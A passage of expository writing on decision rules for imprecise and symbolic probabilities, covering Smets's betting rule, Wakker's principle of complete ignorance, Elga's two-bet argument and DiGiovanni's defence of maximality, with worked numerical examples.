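Objection calculus has no numbers from which to calculate an expected value. Giang and Sandilya (2012), in *Decision Making for Symbolic Probability*, provide a decision theory for the general theory of support to which it belongs. They reduce every act to an equivalent one with only three possible outcomes: the best, the worst and a neutral one. The act's value is the pair

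⟨support for the best outcome, support for the worst outcome⟩

One act is at least as good as another if its first component is at least as high and its second is no higher. If each act is better in one respect, the agent can't compare them.

Suppose an agent knows nothing about a coin and uses the possible/impossible scale, where **1** means possible and **0** means impossible. A bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails has the value ⟨**1**, **1**⟩, since both a gain and a loss are possible. Refusing the bet has the value ⟨**0**, **0**⟩, since neither is possible. The bet is better than refusing with respect to gains but worse with respect to losses, so the agent, like Walley's agent, has no preference between them.

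The theory gives a stranger result if the agent has nothing to lose. A free ticket that pays $10 on heads has the value ⟨**1**, **0**⟩, and so does $10 in cash. The agent is indifferent between them because full support for heads means only that nothing rules it out, and the theory ignores neutral outcomes such as winning nothing. Counting "no prize" as the worst outcome solves this problem by changing the ticket's value to ⟨**1**, **1**⟩, which is worse than the cash's ⟨**1**, **0**⟩.

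For Ellsberg's urn, Giang and Sandilya give red a support of 1/3 and blue a symbolic support, b. They infer from people's preference for betting on red that 1/3 is higher than b. This inference is useful for finding out what someone believes, and they hope to use it with doctors who cannot supply probabilities. But it does not tell someone who has no preference yet which bet to choose.

### Smets's betting rule

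Smets uses belief functions to represent what an agent believes, but converts them into ordinary probabilities when the agent has to act. The conversion divides each mass equally among the answers in its set:

BetP(x) = the sum of m(B)/|B| over every B that contains x

where |B| is the number of answers in B. After the first witness in the museum case, {guard, curator} has a mass of 0.6 and the set of all three suspects has 0.4. The guard and the curator therefore each get 0.6/2 + 0.4/3 ≈ 0.43, and the visitor gets 0.4/3 ≈ 0.13.

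Smets derives this rule mainly from a requirement about averages. Suppose a fair coin toss decides which of two friends visits, and you have to choose one drink to buy beforehand. You know that the first friend wants coke or wine, but you have no idea whether the second wants coke, wine or beer. The rule gives coke 1/2 for the first friend and 1/3 for the second, which average to 5/12. You could instead combine your beliefs first, putting a mass of 1/2 on {coke, wine} and 1/2 on all three drinks. The rule then gives coke 1/4 + 1/6, which is also 5/12. Smets requires the two methods always to agree. His rule is the only one that meets this requirement, is unaffected by relabelling the answers, and gives impossible answers 0.

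In Ellsberg's urn, an agent that follows Smets bets as if red, blue and yellow each had probability 1/3, so it is indifferent between bets I and II and between bets III and IV. Which proportions are unknown therefore makes no difference to its choices, even though its beliefs include that information.

The rule also depends on how the agent lists the possible answers, as Smets shows with a watchman at a power plant. Two unfamiliar alarms go off. According to the manual, the first means that circuit C is in state C1 or C2, and the second means that circuit D is in state D1, D2 or D3. The watchman knows nothing else about the circuits, so his betting probability is 1/2 for C1 and 1/3 for D1. He then reads that C is in state C1 exactly when D is in state D1. Smets holds that neither the watchman's beliefs nor his betting probabilities should change. The watchman believes C1 and D1 to the same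 degree, 0, but bets on them at different odds even though he knows they are equivalent.

This is the problem of Keynes's countries, but now it affects only the agent's actions. Smets's partial answer is that the relevant list depends on which bets are available. If the watchman can't bet on D2 and D3 separately, they count as one option, and D1 gets 1/2. But if someone offers him bets on C's two states and later on D's three, he might pay 50 cents for a $1 ticket on C1 and then sell one on D1 for 34 cents. The tickets cancel out, so he loses 16 cents.

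### The principle of complete ignorance

An agent could instead ignore the number of options. *Dempster Belief Functions Are Based on the Principle of Complete Ignorance* (Wakker, 2000) develops this approach from Wakker's earlier work with Jean-Yves Jaffray. According to the principle, two acts are equally good if they have the same set of possible outcomes. If an agent knows nothing about a race, a ticket that pays $1 if horse 1 wins is as good as a ticket that pays $1 if horse 2 or horse 3 wins, since each may pay $1 or nothing.

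Belief functions apply this principle to part of a problem. In Dempster's version of the theory, a random message with known probabilities first tells the agent which set contains the true answer, and the agent knows nothing about which member of the set it is. Wakker extends the principle in two steps:

1. Two acts are equally good if they have the same possible outcomes under each message.
2. Only the probabilities of the messages matter, so two acts are equally good if they have the same probability of leading to each set of possible outcomes.

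Wakker proves that the second condition holds exactly when acts that produce the same belief function over outcomes are always equally good. Someone who accepts the condition therefore needs only the belief function to make decisions.

The drawback is that an agent can be indifferent between two acts even when one is never worse and sometimes better. In the museum example, the message is either "the guard or the curator did it" or "one of the three did it". Under either message, a $1 ticket on the guard may pay $1 or nothing, and so may a $1 ticket on "the guard or the visitor". The agent therefore considers the two tickets equally good, although the second also pays if the visitor is the thief.

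Wakker considers this the principle's most problematic feature, but notes that expected utility theory also allows such indifference, since an agent can ignore a state with probability 0. But an agent that assigns probability 0 to the visitor's guilt is practically certain that the visitor is innocent, whereas here the agent only lacks evidence of guilt.

Michèle Cohen and Jaffray require the agent to prefer the better ticket, but then two tickets can each be as good as a third without being as good as each other. In the horse race, a ticket on horse 1 is as good as one on horse 2 and as good as one on "horse 2 or horse 3", although the last is better than a ticket on horse 2 alone. Eva's ordering avoids this by not comparing the ticket on horse 1 with the other two. Wakker rejects that solution because people sometimes have to choose, and an observer can't tell from the choice alone whether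 they had a preference.

### Consistency over time

With some further conditions, the principle of complete ignorance makes an act's value depend only on its best and worst possible outcomes. One rule of this kind, proposed by Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the two:

value = α × worst + (1 − α) × best

where α is between 0 and 1 and measures the agent's caution. Giang examines whether such rules give the same value when the agent learns the outcome in stages.

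Suppose that α is 1/2 and a ticket pays $100 if horse 1 wins a race between three horses. An agent that knows nothing about the race values the ticket at $50. Now suppose that it will first learn whether horse 3 won. If horse 3 won, the ticket is worthless. If not, the agent still knows nothing about horses 1 and 2, so it values the ticket at $50. An agent that plans in stages therefore expects the ticket to be worth either $0 or $50 after the news and values it at $25 beforehand, half of its value for the same ticket when it considers the whole race at once.

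Smets's rule has a similar problem if the agent applies it from scratch at each stage. The ticket is worth $33 if the agent considers all three horses at once, but $25 if the agent first considers whether horse 3 won and then, if it didn't, which of the other two did.

Giang proves that only one family of rules avoids this. Giang assumes that the agent can compare all acts, that a better outcome never lowers an act's value, and that small changes in outcomes do not make the value jump. The agent must then pick a fixed amount, a, and value every act at the middle one of three numbers: its worst outcome, its best outcome and a. If a is $40, the ticket is worth $40, because 40 lies between 0 and 100. The two-stage version is also worth $40, because its possible values are $0 and $40, and the middle one of 0, 40 and 40 is 40. The family includes always judging an act by its worst outcome, which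 happens when a is at the bottom of the scale, and always judging it by its best, which happens when a is at the top.

This consistency has a serious drawback. If a is $40, a ticket that pays $50 on horse 1 is also worth exactly $40, so the agent would pay nothing extra to double the prize to $100. An agent that judges only by the worst outcome would pay nothing for either ticket.

### Elga's two bets

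Other problems arise when an agent makes several choices in a row. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, considers two bets on a proposition H, such as "It will rain tomorrow":

| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both | win $5 | win $5 |

Someone offers you bet A and, as soon as you decide, bet B. You know in advance that both offers are coming and that you will learn nothing about H in between. You care only about the money. Elga argues that no perfectly rational agent would refuse both, because accepting both guarantees $5.

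An agent with a single credence p in H always accepts at least one of the bets. The expected value of A is 15 − 25p, which is positive if p is below 0.6, and that of B is 25p − 10, which is positive if p is above 0.4. If the agent's credences instead range from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of A is anywhere from −$5 to $12.50, and that of B is anywhere from −$7.50 to $10. Rules such as Levi's and Walley's allow the agent to refuse each bet when it is offered, so the agent could end up with nothing.

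Elga considers a possible solution, the midpoint rule, under which you bet as if your credence were the middle of the interval, here 0.45. But credal sets are meant for cases where the evidence does not justify an exact number. Suppose a stranger has pulled toothpaste, a live jellyfish and more toothpaste out of a bag. If your evidence fixes no exact credence that toothpaste will come next, it would be odd for it to require you to value a $100 ticket on toothpaste at exactly $45. The rule can also lose money. If you knew nothing about which of three museum suspects was the thief, you would value a $1 ticket on each at 50 cents. Buying them one at a time, you might spend $1.50 on three tickets that together pay $1.

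A better reply is that ranking options by their lowest expected value does not lead you to refuse both bets if you think ahead. If you accept A, accepting B as well will raise your lowest expected value from −$5 to $5, so you know you will accept it. If you refuse A, you will also refuse B, because its lowest expected value is −$7.50, and end up with $0. You therefore accept A, since $5 is better than $0. Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich pointed this out, and Elga (2012) accepts the correction in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*.

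But Elga adds that this rule can make an agent pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose you can spend 40 cents on a ticket that pays $1 if White's painted coin lands heads. Before you see the coin, the ticket is worth 50 cents to you, so you expect to gain 10 cents by buying it. If you see the coin first, dilation spreads your credence in heads over the whole range from 0 to 1, and you will refuse to buy. You would therefore pay up to 10 cents not to look.

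In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler also argues that Elga has not shown that credal sets violate his requirement. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that an agent with a credal set can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and they accept rules that merely permit refusing both bets. They point out that if Elga's argument worked, a similar one would show that any two goods can be compared, which seems too strong.

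Under maximality, whether you may refuse both bets depends on whether you choose a whole plan or one bet at a time. If you compare plans at the start, accepting both bets is better than refusing both on every probability function, which rules out refusing both. But once you have refused A, the $5 is no longer available, and B alone is not better than nothing on every function, so you may refuse it too. To avoid Elga's result, you must either predict your later choices, as in the reply based on lowest expected value, or accept B because you refused A. Levi does not think the two choices must fit the same probability function. That is hard to accept in Elga's example, where you knew about both offers from the beginning and could have had $5 for certain.

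### Other grounds for choice, or a best guess

DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Should you go with your best guess?* that an agent can decline to rank two options by their consequences and still have good reasons to choose between them. For example, pausing AI development might make a global catastrophe less likely by giving safety researchers and governments time to prepare, but it might also come too early to help or restrain only the more careful developers. After weighing these considerations, an agent may still find no reason to call the pause helpful, harmful or neutral on balance.

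DiGiovanni uses maximality to rule out any option that is worse than another on every probability function. The agent can then choose among the remaining options on grounds other than their total consequences. These might include a duty to act against an ongoing wrong, or a moral rule against certain kinds of action. The agent could also spend more time working out how to make such decisions.

Critics think maximality permits too much. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen compares a charity that distributes malaria nets with one that grants wishes to sick children. Saving lives affects population growth, which could have large effects on the distant future, both good and bad. If the agent cares about all these effects, maximality may permit a donation to either charity. DiGiovanni replies that the difficulty comes from trying to account for every consequence for all time. Maximality still rules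 out wandering blindly into traffic, since that is more dangerous than using the pavement under every reasonable probability function.

The case for acting on a best guess starts from the fact that people have to act anyway. DiGiovanni quotes Nate Soares's argument that every decision is a kind of bet, so an agent must eventually turn its uncertainty into a choice. Gregory Lewis adds that people who give precise forecasts of difficult political events do better than chance, and suggests that similar guesses about which actions do more good would be better than nothing. A 2026 forum post that shares the title of Elga's paper, *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, uses Elga's argument to dismiss the worry that people may have no impartial reason to prefer one action to another.

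However, Elga's argument does not provide a best guess. It requires an agent to have some precise credence, but Elga stresses that the same evidence may permit more than one. Agents with credences of 0.3 and 0.7 in rain each accept one of his bets, but not the same one. An ignorant agent would still need a reason to adopt one credence instead of the other.

Taking the midpoint of the agent's range does not settle how it should act either, because, as DiGiovanni points out, the midpoint depends on how the agent models the problem. For example, suppose a plan works only if two independent steps both succeed, and each has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. The plan's probability of success is then between 0.04 and 0.64, with a midpoint of 0.34. But taking the midpoint for each step first gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

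DiGiovanni grants that forecasters' record is evidence that fairly precise credences are useful in politics. But this record does not show how precise they should be, and forecasters have no comparable record for the distant future. Declining to give an exact probability also differs from picking one at random, so beating chance does not show that forecasters would beat someone who gave a range.

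An agent may have no other grounds for choosing. For example, someone might have to bet on heads or tails with an unknown coin and care only about the money. On DiGiovanni's view, this person may choose either side, and choosing heads does not mean they consider heads more likely.
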